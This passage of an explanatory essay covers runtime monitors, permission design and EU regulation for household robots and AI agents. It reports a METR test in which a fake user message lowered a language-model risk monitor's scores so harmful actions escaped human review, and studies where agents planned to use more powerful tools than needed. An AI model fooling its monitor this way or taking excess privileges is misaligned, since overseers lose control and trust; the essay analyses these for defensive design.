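Many of the household designs do more than halt the device. A control barrier function, for instance, replaces a dangerous command with a nearby safe one. Schneider found that this kind of replacement doesn't materially change which rules a monitor can enforce. A monitor can enforce more rules if it can hold actions back and release them later.

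Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), analysed monitors that can hold back a program's actions and release them later, which they call edit automata. Suppose a home robot may order groceries only if the owner approves the total. The monitor lets the planner add items one by one as if each had gone through, but sends nothing to the shop. If the owner approves, the monitor sends the whole order. Otherwise, it discards the order. Databases handle transactions in much the same way.

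For runs that eventually end, as chores do, an edit automaton can in theory enforce any rule that a program can check, provided that doing nothing obeys the rule. "Finish the mopping" does not qualify, because doing nothing breaks it. Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata can also enforce rules they call renewal properties on a device that runs indefinitely. An endless run obeys such a rule exactly when infinitely many of its initial segments obey it.

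One of their examples also works in a kitchen. Suppose a robot must eventually close every cupboard it opens. It could open cupboard A, open B, close A, open A again, close B, and so on forever. It eventually closes each cupboard every time it opens it, but after the first step at least one is always open. A monitor that held back the robot's actions until they would leave every cupboard closed would never release them. Engineers could avoid the problem with a stricter rule that allows only one open cupboard at a time.

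These results assume that the monitor can hold back an action while the program continues as if it had happened. Ligatti and colleagues concede that this fails for an email whose reply the program needs, and for any action whose effect depends on when it happens. Most physical actions have both problems. A robot can't carry on as if a cup were full when the monitor has held back the pour, and if the monitor releases the pour a minute later, the cup may have moved. Editing is therefore much more useful for orders, messages and settings than for arm movements. LEASH's last check before the gripper opens is in effect a decision about whether to halt.

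### Permitted actions that add up to harm

A robot may cut raw chicken and slice tomatoes, but it must not slice the tomatoes with a knife it has used on the chicken without washing the knife first. A check that evaluates each action separately will allow both, even if the knife is unwashed.

This rule is a safety property, and a monitor needs very little memory to enforce it. In Schneider's example, a program must not send messages after it has read a file, and the monitor has just two states, before the read and after it. A kitchen monitor could keep one bit for each knife. Cutting chicken sets the bit to "contaminated", washing the knife resets it to "clean", and the monitor allows the knife to cut tomatoes only when the bit is "clean".

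Finding all the dangerous combinations is harder, since 200 movable objects form about 1.3 million groups of three.

Harm can also build up through repetition. Suppose a rule lets the robot shift an ornament by up to 2 cm each time it dusts. A vase 15 cm from the edge of a shelf could reach the edge after eight dustings, even though each one obeyed the rule. This case is easy to fix with a rule about the vase's distance from the edge, which works for any number of dustings.

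Two devices can also cause harm together through actions that each is permitted to take. A home robot might drape a wet towel over an electric heater that is off, and an hour later the thermostat might switch the heater on and start a fire. The robot's monitor has no access to the heating schedule, and the thermostat's chip gets no information about the towel. Schneider recommends giving each part of a system its own monitor where possible, because this is more efficient and requires less trust in the other parts. But separate monitors can enforce only rules whose events all occur in one part. Preventing the fire would require a record shared between the devices or a heater with its own cut-out.

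Even a correct rule can fail if its terms are poorly defined. Schneider warns that "no sending after reading" is worthless if the program can send messages in a way that the definition of "send" leaves out. The kitchen rule similarly depends on what counts as "wash". If the monitor changes the bit when the robot starts to rinse the knife, an interruption can leave the knife dirty but recorded as clean.

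### How often a detector misses a hand

A rule about a knife near a hand is only as good as the perception that finds the hand. Suppose a robot makes 500 checks a day while a hand is near the knife and another 500 while none is. Its detector misses one hand in 1,000 and raises a false alarm in 1% of the checks without a hand. These rates are invented, and the calculation treats the errors as independent. The chance of at least one miss in a day is

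1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%,

and over a week it is about 97%. The robot also stops needlessly five times a day. A miss is not an injury, since the knife may be still or the hand may move away, but the rule gives no protection at that moment.

To reduce the daily chance of a miss to 1%, the detector could miss only about one hand in 50,000. Engineers would need roughly 150,000 independent checks without a miss to confirm that rate with 95% confidence.

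If errors are independent, taking two pictures and stopping if either shows a hand cuts the miss rate to one in a million and the daily chance of a miss to 0.05%, but doubles the needless stops to about ten. However, whatever hides a hand in one picture, such as glare or an oven glove, will probably hide it in the next. In the worst case, the second picture adds only false alarms. A sensor that works differently, such as a thermal camera, would probably help more than a second picture from the same sensor.

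### Rules written on the spot

If nobody can list the rules beforehand, a model might write them while the robot operates. In *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026), Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues built CORE, which does this for robots that move around but don't handle objects. A vision-language model uses the camera image to describe safe and unsafe regions with the terms "on", "near", "around" and "between". For example, it might forbid the area around a wet-floor sign, or the gaps between traffic cones in a row even though the robot could easily drive through them.

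A second model finds the named objects in the image, and ordinary code marks the regions on a map of the floor. The code counts how many times each square of the map was observed to be safe or unsafe, and opens the square to the robot if at least half of those observations were safe. A control barrier function then keeps the robot inside the open squares.

Ravichandran and colleagues tested CORE in a simulated warehouse, hospital and residential area. In 30 of the 60 runs, the robot's ordinary controller was heading somewhere it should not go. The table compares four versions that all enforced their rules the same way.

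| Where the rules came from | Unsafe runs prevented, of 30 | Safe runs completed, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| People who knew the scene | 29 | 30 |
| CORE, from camera images | 28 | 29 |
| A language model, before the robot set off | 5 | 28 |
| Obstacle avoidance only | 0 | 30 |

Enforcement almost never failed when the robot had the right rules (first row), which supports those who want written rules. But general rules written in advance missed most of the hazards (third row), which supports their critics. CORE nearly matched the results in the first row, but it relied on a learned model to write the rules.

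The researchers then ran CORE on Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, in a laboratory with people, desks and hazard signs. They tested three safe and three unsafe tasks five times each. CORE succeeded in 26 of the 30 trials, 13 safe and 13 unsafe, while obstacle avoidance alone prevented none of the unsafe tasks. In one of the four failures, the model wrote a rule so cautious that it blocked a safe route. In the other three, the system misidentified objects or put the boundary in the wrong place. The robot never crossed a boundary that CORE had drawn correctly.

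Thirty trials are too few to establish a failure rate. Two failures in 15 unsafe trials are consistent with a true rate as high as 40%, even if the five repetitions of each task were independent. The trials give clearer evidence of where failures arise, since all of the failures came before the enforcement step.

The vision-language model is also slow. It described unsafe regions correctly 85% of the time in a set of 100 images and took 4.1 seconds per answer. A robot moving at half a metre a second would travel about 2 m while it waited. A smaller model took 2.2 seconds, but its accuracy was only 67%. In some of the simulated failures, the model recognised the hazard only after the robot had reached it.

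Ravichandran and colleagues also derive a guarantee that at least 90% of journeys stay safe. They account for the fact that a hazard that is hard to see now will probably still be hard to see a moment later, and they reserve a third of the permitted risk for scenes in which the model can't recognise the hazard at all. The guarantee depends on an accurate estimate of how often the model detects hazards.

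### Whether the rule still fits

Enforcing a rule correctly doesn't help if the rule doesn't fit the situation. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) describe two conditions for a protection, validity and viability, in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, a position paper from the University of California, Berkeley. A protection is valid if the limits in force still express what the household wants protected, given the present scene and what happened earlier, and viable if the robot still has some way to respect those limits. The paper reports no experiments of its own and argues mainly from household examples.

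In one example, the owner asks a robot to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher near the table's edge. The robot checks that its arm will not touch the pitcher, lifts the lamp, and the cord pulls the pitcher to the floor. The robot obeyed its collision rule, but the rule was no longer valid because it left out the connection between the two objects. A better rule, such as "do not move anything attached to something fragile", is easy to write, but the robot has to see the cord to apply it. If the cord's path is hidden, Tsai and colleagues would have the robot look from another angle or ask the owner. The robot should treat a fact it can't establish as unknown rather than assume that moving the object is safe.

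Another example concerns memory. A robot wipes up washable paint with a dark cloth, and someone interrupts it while it is rinsing the cloth. Later the owner asks it to wipe a light-coloured chair. The cloth is dark and folded, so the camera can't show whether any paint remains, and the task record may read "cleaned". Tsai and colleagues argue that the robot should remain barred from using the cloth until it has evidence that this particular cloth is clean. They note that SafeManip, a simulated benchmark, already includes a rule about contaminated tools. But the simulator supplies the record of which tools are contaminated, and a real kitchen has no such record.

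Both rules would satisfy Schneider's definition, because the pitcher falls and the paint reaches the chair at definite moments. The difficulty is observing the facts early enough to act on them.

### When the robot cannot simply stop

Schneider's monitors can always halt a program without breaking a safety property, because a halted program takes no more steps and so can't take a forbidden one. But a robot's surroundings keep changing after it stops. If someone steps in front of a robot carrying a hot drink, an abrupt stop can throw the drink at them. Rejecting the task doesn't help either, because the robot is still holding the cup.

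*Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots* (Hynninen and Kyrki, 2026) presents an emergency stop that finds the fastest way to halt without spilling. In one of the movements tested on a Franka robot arm, cited by Tsai and colleagues, a stop that ignored the liquid took 0.73 seconds, but the water's surface tilted by 22.3° and water spilled. A stop that accounted for the liquid took 0.87 seconds and kept the tilt to 5.3°. In a cup 8 cm wide, if the tilted surface stays flat, the water would rise about 1.6 cm at the side in the first stop and 0.4 cm in the second.

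A robot braking evenly from 0.5 m/s would travel about 18 cm in the first case and 22 cm in the second, gentler stop. The difference is small, but if the monitor always waited until the last 18 cm to brake, a robot that needed the gentler stop would either collide or spill its load. The monitor therefore needs data on what the robot is carrying before an emergency begins.

Cutting the power to a humanoid makes it fall, so its emergency stop has to be a program that keeps it balanced, and that program will not work from every posture. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) trains a network in simulation to predict whether such a program can still bring the robot safely to rest, and demonstrates it on Unitree's G1. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) combines two learned estimates, one based on how often a particular stopping program succeeded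 and the other on the physics of the robot's state. The robot tries to stop only if both estimates are favourable. Otherwise it falls, with its joints resisting the motion to soften the landing.

Falling softly may be the best remaining choice for a robot with empty hands, but not for one holding a kettle over a child. The estimates are also learned, so they lack the proof that comes with a Simplex backup. They are most useful if the robot consults them continuously and slows down while it can still stop.

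The same problem affects permissions that expire. If a signed mission runs out while the robot is holding a full pan, the robot has no permitted actions left, but it still has to put the pan down. Standing permissions for emergencies should therefore include putting a load down safely as well as stopping. Tsai and colleagues call the desired result safe non-completion, where the chore fails but the protection holds.

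### Measuring how much harm fits into rules

Tsai and colleagues propose tests that change only one relevant fact in a scene. The lamp test changes the path of the cord but keeps the request and the positions of the lamp and pitcher the same. In the cloth test, the final scene is always the same, but the robot has either verified that the cloth is clean, left the rinse unfinished, or merely recorded the cloth as clean. The testers then measure how much paint reaches a piece of white fabric. To test stopping, they vary the load, the floor's grip and the space available, work out when a safe stop is possible, and compare this with what the robot chooses to do.

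A similar test would have the robot hand someone a cold, a warm and a dangerously hot glass. All three may look the same to a camera. In the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition for simulated household robots, the controllers receive only colour images, depth and the robot's joint positions, although the simulator can track temperature. If a controller fails the glass test under those conditions, adding a temperature sensor may help more than improving the rule.

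These tests can show whether a robot follows a particular rule, but not what share of household harm such rules would cover. CORE's results can't show this either, because the researchers chose hazards that their four spatial terms could describe. The share could be estimated by collecting accidents and near misses from trials of home robots. Hospital injury reports, which Google DeepMind used for its ASIMOV benchmark, are easier to obtain, but they record injuries in homes without robots and leave out ruined belongings.

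The order of work matters, because almost any accident can be turned into a rule afterwards. One group should write the rules before seeing the records. A second group would then count how many of the incidents break a rule at a definite moment. For those incidents, engineers could replay the robot's sensor data to find out whether it could have detected the danger, and then whether it still had a safe response. If the rules covered 80% of the incidents, the sensors could have detected 60% of those, and a safe response remained in 75% of the detected cases, then

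0.8 × 0.6 × 0.75 = 36%

of the harm would have been preventable by rules. About 385 randomly chosen incidents would give the share to within five percentage points. The researchers should also apply the same rules to ordinary hours without incidents and count the needless stops, since a rule against all movement would score very well on accidents alone.

The separate percentages would be more useful than the total. If few incidents broke a rule written in advance, that would be a reason to use trained restraint, or models that write rules on the spot, as CORE does. If detection was poor, robots would need different sensors. If safe responses were scarce, robots would need to move more slowly and carry lighter loads.

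## Who sets the limits, and what they cost the owner

A robot limited to slower speeds and lighter loads does less housework for the same money, so somebody has to decide how much usefulness to give up for protection. The manufacturer knows which tasks the robot does badly and wants recordings from real homes. The owner knows what is in the house and wants the chores done. A remote operator needs access to finish a job, and lawmakers want rules that also protect households whose owners never open the settings.

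### What the owner can set today

Most robot vacuums that build a map let the owner draw no-go zones on it in an app. Many thermostats let the owner lock the controls or restrict them to a range of temperatures. These settings are easy to enforce because each one depends on a position or temperature the device already measures. But if the vacuum misjudges its position by 20 cm, the no-go line moves by the same amount. A landlord can also use a thermostat's lock against the tenant who has to live with the temperature.

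NEO's owner has more choices, though 1X has kept some decisions for itself. According to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*, the owner can list the harder tasks for remote operators, but the robot can't pick up hot, sharp or very heavy things.

| Matter | Who decides | What the setting leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms | The owner marks some as off limits | The robot never cleans them |
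| Operator's visits | The owner schedules and admits each one | The operator sees the rooms the robot enters |
| Operator's chores | The owner lists them | The operator could touch other things on the way |
| Training on recordings | The owner can refuse | Some sensor data still goes to 1X's servers |
| Hot, sharp and very heavy things | 1X rules them out | The robot must recognise them |
| Cooking | 1X blocks it at first | A later update could allow it |

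1X also promises to blur people in the operator's view, but SMARTmania points out that the operator could still see the dishes in the sink and the letters on the table.

1X says NEO works even if the owner refuses to share data for training. But NEO still needs an internet connection, because it sometimes uses 1X's servers to finish a chore. An owner who wants no pictures to leave the house would need a separate setting that blocks such transfers, and would have to accept that some chores would then fail.

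### A person at the controls

On its product page, 1X describes NEO as autonomous by default, with an expert available for chores it has not learned. The Jerusalem Post reports that Bernt Børnich, the company's chief executive, admitted that human operators will do most of the work at first. Both statements can be true if most chores are new to the robot, but then the owner will have to give operators access routinely. In an early press trial, a human operator needed two minutes to fold one garment. At that speed, folding 20 garments would let the operator see into the home for 40 minutes.

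Supporters reply that people already give up some privacy when they let in a housekeeper or a plumber. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports this argument and the sceptics' answer that a robot in the house adds the risk of hacking, even when the company has vetted its operators. The comparison with a housekeeper is fair for what a person sees during one visit, but weaker for recordings, which a company can keep and show to other people.

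The Robot Report argues that 1X should embrace remote work and sell NEO as a body for workers who may be miles away, provided the company is open about when a person is in control. Børnich expects that remote operation will never disappear. In Xataka's *Bern Bornich, CEO de 1X*, he describes using NEO to attend meetings at his company while he travels. Better autonomy will therefore reduce the number of operator sessions, but the robot will still need a protected way for people to connect.

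CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* reports that Tau's cleaning service costs $30 an hour, although TecnoAndroid had described it as free. Tau's robots also depend on operators for physical safety. Alexander Koch, who runs Tau, says that technicians keep people and robots apart and can make a robot lie down on the floor. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, warns that a fallen humanoid may thrash about as it gets up and that its grippers can pinch. He would keep it away from children. If a technician is the main protection against such injuries, the robot needs another safeguard for when the connection drops.

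An operator should have only the authority the job requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies this rule to software agents that hand part of a task to another agent, and the rule suits human operators equally well. Ordinary code can enforce the schedule and keep the robot out of closed rooms. The list of chores is harder to enforce, because an operator's hand movements, like a VLA model's joint positions, don't specify the target object. Limits on force and speed can apply regardless of who or what is controlling the robot.

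Where the system checks the owner's consent also affects who can bypass it. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes a Reddit user who fears that police with a warrant could order an operator to look through the owner's wallet while the owner is out. This is speculation, but the design choice it raises is real. If 1X's server decides whether an operator may connect, anyone who controls the server can skip the owner's approval. If the robot itself requires a key stored on the owner's phone, the company would have to change the robot's software before it could skip that approval.

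### Whether owners read what they approve

Home robots with arms have only begun to ship, so the evidence on how people handle permissions comes from phones and software agents. In 2012, Android phones still listed an app's permissions before installation. *Android Permissions* (Felt et al., 2012) found that only 17% of participants paid attention to the list during an installation, and that 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. Phones have since changed their prompts, but a robot's permissions are harder to explain than a phone's.

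The 93% approval rate that Tu and Tu cite for users of Anthropic's coding agent supports the same conclusion. Most of the requests may have deserved approval, so the rate does not prove that the users were careless. But a prompt protects little if people approve at that rate regardless of what it says. Suppose a home robot asks for approval 30 times a day, or 10,950 times a year, and one request in 500 is for an action the owner would regret. An owner who approved 93% of all requests without reading them would let through about 20 of the 22 or so regrettable actions each year.

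A designer can work out when a question is worth asking. Let p be the chance that the owner does not want the action, H the damage it would do, r the chance that the owner notices the problem in the prompt, and c the cost of the interruption. The robot should ask only when

prH > c.

If an interruption takes attention worth 5 cents and the owner notices half the problems (r = 0.5), a 1% chance of throwing out a $20 letter justifies a question, because 0.5 × 0.01 × $20 = 10 cents. But r falls as questions become more frequent, so needless prompts about a mug make the prompt about the letter less useful. If the owner notices only a tenth of the problems, the same question is worth 2 cents, less than the attention it takes.

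*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes that if a required reviewer misses the deadline, an AI agent should wait or stop and should never treat silence as approval. That is the right default for a robot that requests permission to open the front door while its owner is in a meeting, as long as it keeps its standing permission to put down whatever it is holding.

### A policy written by a model

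If owners won't read permission lists, a language model could write them. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that a phone app has a developer who can declare what the app needs, but an agent that takes requests in ordinary language has only a user, who may know nothing about security. The paper suggests policy assistants that talk to the user, fill gaps in the request and decide when to show a permission screen.

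The owner of a home robot could say "organize the entryway" and answer one question, such as whether the robot may throw away any paper. The assistant would then write the permissions for coats, shoes and letters.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) reaches the optimistic conclusion that setting an agent's permissions for each task is feasible. Companies give employees permissions by role because nobody could reset them for every task. An AI agent's task, however, arrives as text that a program can read, so the program can compute the permissions when it assigns the work. The agent never receives credentials that its task doesn't require, so it can't misuse them, however capable it becomes.

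Feasible permissions may still be wrong. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026), which Zabolotnii cites, tested how well models write permission lists. Each model received a task and a description of the computer, then listed the files an agent should be able to read, change or run. The benchmark has 120 tasks, with permission labels that people reviewed and programs that test whether the agent can finish the job and whether an attack succeeds.

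Frontier models often left out permissions the task needed and, in the same tests, granted others it did not need, some of them sensitive. This is more troubling than being only too strict or only too generous, because no single adjustment corrects both errors. Giving the models more time to reason did not help. Each became more consistent in its own kind of mistake, granting either so many permissions that it exposed too much or so few that the task failed.

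Even rare omissions would be a nuisance at home. Suppose emptying a dishwasher takes 12 permissions and a model has a 2% chance of omitting each one, independently of the others. The chance of a complete list is 0.98¹² ≈ 78%, so the robot would get stuck in more than one chore in five. It would then abandon the chore or ask the owner for the missing permission, which would bring back the prompts the model was supposed to replace.

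Yan and colleagues reduced the errors by splitting the work into two steps. The model first simulates carrying out the task and lists everything it would need. It then checks whether the task justifies each entry and whether the entry is sensitive. Success on sensitive tasks rose by up to 15.8% for the models that tended to be too strict, and attacks succeeded less often with every model tested. The study concerned files on a computer, and a kitchen has no equivalent list of everything the robot could touch.

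Even with a good list, an agent may plan to use more powerful tools than it needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents did so in over 30% of cases. It suggests that agents should consider each tool's privilege while planning, before a gate has to refuse a request. A single permission can also cover too much. The paper's example is a common kind of access token for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The token can give an agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can change data, in every code repository the user can reach. A smart-home account that covers all the locks, cameras and heaters creates the same problem.

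An attacker may also try to influence the author of the policy. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a manipulated prompt could request broader permissions than the user intended. Zabolotnii describes a related weakness in an experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A language model scored each proposed action for risk, and any action that scored at least 3 out of 10 had to wait for a person. When METR's testers inserted a fake user message, the average score of a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7, and in 12 of 30 runs the score was below the threshold.

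A household could limit the damage by letting the model only narrow the permissions. If M is what the manufacturer allows, O what the owner allows and T what the model considers necessary for the task, the robot receives

M ∩ O ∩ T,

the permissions that appear on all three lists. A forgotten entry in T can stop a chore, but a mistaken or manipulated entry cannot open a room that the owner has closed. The model can still leave too much open within those limits, so this works only if somebody has set M and O sensibly.

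People who write rules overlook things too. Zabolotnii tested a set of fixed gates for coding agents on 124 cases that another company's model had written without seeing the gates. The gates let through 35 of 79 deliberate faults. Counting only the 62 faults they were supposed to cover, they missed 16. A manufacturer should therefore ask people who did not write its rules to test them.

### The machinery law and its exception

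Under European law, the manufacturer sets many of the limits. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It covers machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with some autonomy, and it forbids such a machine's control system to cause actions "beyond its defined task and movement space". The duty applies to the whole control system, so a manufacturer can meet it with permissions, motion limits or a task gate, without proving what the model has learned.

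The regulation does not specify how narrowly the manufacturer must define the task. A definition such as "household chores" would cover almost anything NEO might do. Defining the task as "folding laundry on a table" would restrict the robot effectively, but few people would pay $20,000 for a robot limited to that task.

Under the regulation, the manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor the people operating it may alter settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. An owner could therefore bar a robot from the bedroom but could not raise the cap on its grip force to a dangerous level. Manufacturers must also design hazards out first, then guard against those that remain, and only then warn users about the rest, so they cannot rely on a warning in the manual where a force limit is possible.

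Several rules would apply to remote operation. If a machine can be controlled from more than one position, using one must lock out the others, except for their stop controls, so the owner's stop button would have to work while an operator was steering. A lost wireless connection must not lead to a hazard. The machine must also log interventions and new versions of its safety software, and keep these records for five years. The log exists so that authorities can check compliance, and the clause gives the owner no right to read it.

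All this may not apply to most household devices. The regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if they fall under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment. A vacuum with Wi-Fi is radio equipment, so the exclusion covers it. A thermostat hardly counts as machinery, because the definition requires a drive system and a moving part.

A humanoid that does housework is harder to classify, because the regulation does not define "household appliance". The European Commission's guide to the older Machinery Directive, which has a similar exclusion, describes household appliances as equipment for housekeeping functions such as washing, cleaning and cooking. A laundry robot fits that description fairly well. If a regulator or court agreed, the only rule about leaving a task would not cover the robot most able to leave its task. General safety requirements for radio equipment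 would still apply, but these don't mention a task.

The term "self-evolving" is also unclear. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, notes that the regulation gives no explicit technical definition and argues that the term covers much more than many technologists would assume. It could cover only machines that keep learning in the home, or any trained controller, even one whose weights never change after it leaves the factory.

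According to a summary by the European Parliament, an outside body must assess safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour, and machines that contain them. This gives manufacturers a reason to keep safety functions in specified software. For example, a robot may need the assessment if it relies on a neural network to detect hands and stop the arm, but may avoid it if its force limit runs on a simple chip.

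### Updates that change the rules

1X sells a robot that is supposed to improve after purchase. An update that unlocked cooking would give the robot access to knives and hot pans without the owner changing any settings. The app could present the update as a permission change, such as "may now handle objects above 50 °C", and leave the new permission off until the owner accepts it. Because such prompts would be rare and about something serious, people are more likely to read them than a daily question about mugs.

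The Machinery Regulation helps only partly. Its definition of a "substantial modification" covers digital changes that affect safety, but only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan them. A planned cooking update would fall outside the definition, so the manufacturer's original risk assessment ought to cover it.

The Cyber Resilience Act, another EU regulation, applies to nearly all products that connect to a network, including vacuums and thermostats. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and the other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Products must then have a secure default configuration, process only the data that their purpose requires, and have suitable controls against unauthorised access, such as authentication and access management. The act counts the manufacturer's cloud as part of the product when the product needs it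 to work, so the duties would cover faults such as Shark's unrestricted certificate.

Under the act, manufacturers must normally install security updates automatically by default, with an easy way to opt out. They must also separate security updates from new functions where technically feasible, so an owner could accept a repair to the robot's login system without also accepting a new cooking function. But the act is about cybersecurity and, unlike the Machinery Regulation, has no rule about a defined task. Its rules on unauthorised access were not written to stop a learned controller from opening the wrong drawer using access the manufacturer gave it.

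### What the technical standards test

Engineers can use technical standards to show that a product meets general safety duties. IEC 60335, the main international series for household appliances, requires manufacturers to build in safeguards against faults such as corrupted memory or a stalled clock when software is part of a protective circuit. The related standard for automatic controls, IEC 60730, puts software into class A if safety doesn't depend on it, class B if it prevents unsafe operation, and class C if it prevents special hazards such as an explosion.

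These checks work well for a thermostat with a separate chip, because the learned schedule can stay in class A while the short program that switches off the heating at 26 °C goes into class B. They work poorly for a learned safety function, because a memory test can show that the processor is using the right weights, but not that the controller can recognise a child with them.

ISO 13482, published in 2014, applies more closely to a home robot with arms because it covers personal care robots, including mobile servants. Its revision widens the scope to service robots. The standard rates safety-related controls by performance level, a measure of how rarely they fail dangerously. Level d, a common target for industrial robots, requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, or about 114 years of continuous operation. That figure covers random hardware failures. Engineers rely on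 careful specification, review and testing to deal with software errors, but nobody can review a network's weights line by line. UL 3300, a North American standard for service, education and entertainment robots, is another route to certification for consumer machines.

### The price of tight and loose limits

Manufacturers have a serious argument for asking owners to relax the limits. Børnich describes privacy as a sliding scale on which the robot works better as the owner shares more data, and he says the company cannot improve the product without data from homes. He has a point, because ordinary houses contain a far greater variety of objects and rooms than a factory does. The Jerusalem Post reported that early buyers would have to agree to let operators look into their homes, though 1X now says owners can opt out of data use at any time.

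The argument for sharing recordings is stronger for owners as a group than for any one owner. 1X trains a shared model, so a household that refuses to share loses little because it still benefits from other households' recordings. If everyone refused, the robot would improve much more slowly. The company could pay for recordings or lower the rent for people who share them, instead of presenting sharing as a condition of having a good robot.

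Tight limits on rooms and objects cost the individual owner more. Fortune (2025) estimates that a weekly housekeeper at $220 a visit costs as much as a $20,000 NEO in under two years. The exact figure is 91 visits, or about 21 months. If closed rooms and forbidden objects left the robot able to do only half of a housekeeper's work, it would take three and a half years to pay for itself, before counting repairs. Zabolotnii notes that systems that stop whenever a check fails can also cause harm by delaying care or denying a service. For example, an owner who can't lift a saucepan may be worse off if the robot isn't allowed to touch one.

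The effect of security rules on performance and expense also depends on the model. *Permission Denied* (2026) found this variation among 12 coding agents run under increasingly strict security policies. A rule that severely impairs one robot controller may therefore hardly affect the next, so a manufacturer should measure the effect again before loosening the rule. *Permission Denied* did not measure how much the stricter policies improved security.

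Critics answer that the company gets the data and the sales while the household suffers the accidents. Goldberg worries about injuries and also about receipts and bills in view of Tau's cameras. Koch replies that Tau has "full control" over the data because the cameras, network and computers are its own. That may reassure customers about outsiders, but not about Tau itself. Kathleen McGee says in TechRadar's report that buyers should be very clear about how a company uses and shares their data. But even a well-informed buyer also decides for guests and children, who cannot change the settings.

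The law is moving some of the financial risk back to manufacturers. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and can make a manufacturer liable for defects that its updates introduce. An owner whose robot floods the kitchen after such an update could claim for the damage without proving negligence, but would generally have to show that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the flood. If the owner had loosened a setting beforehand, the owner and manufacturer would probably argue about which of them was responsible.
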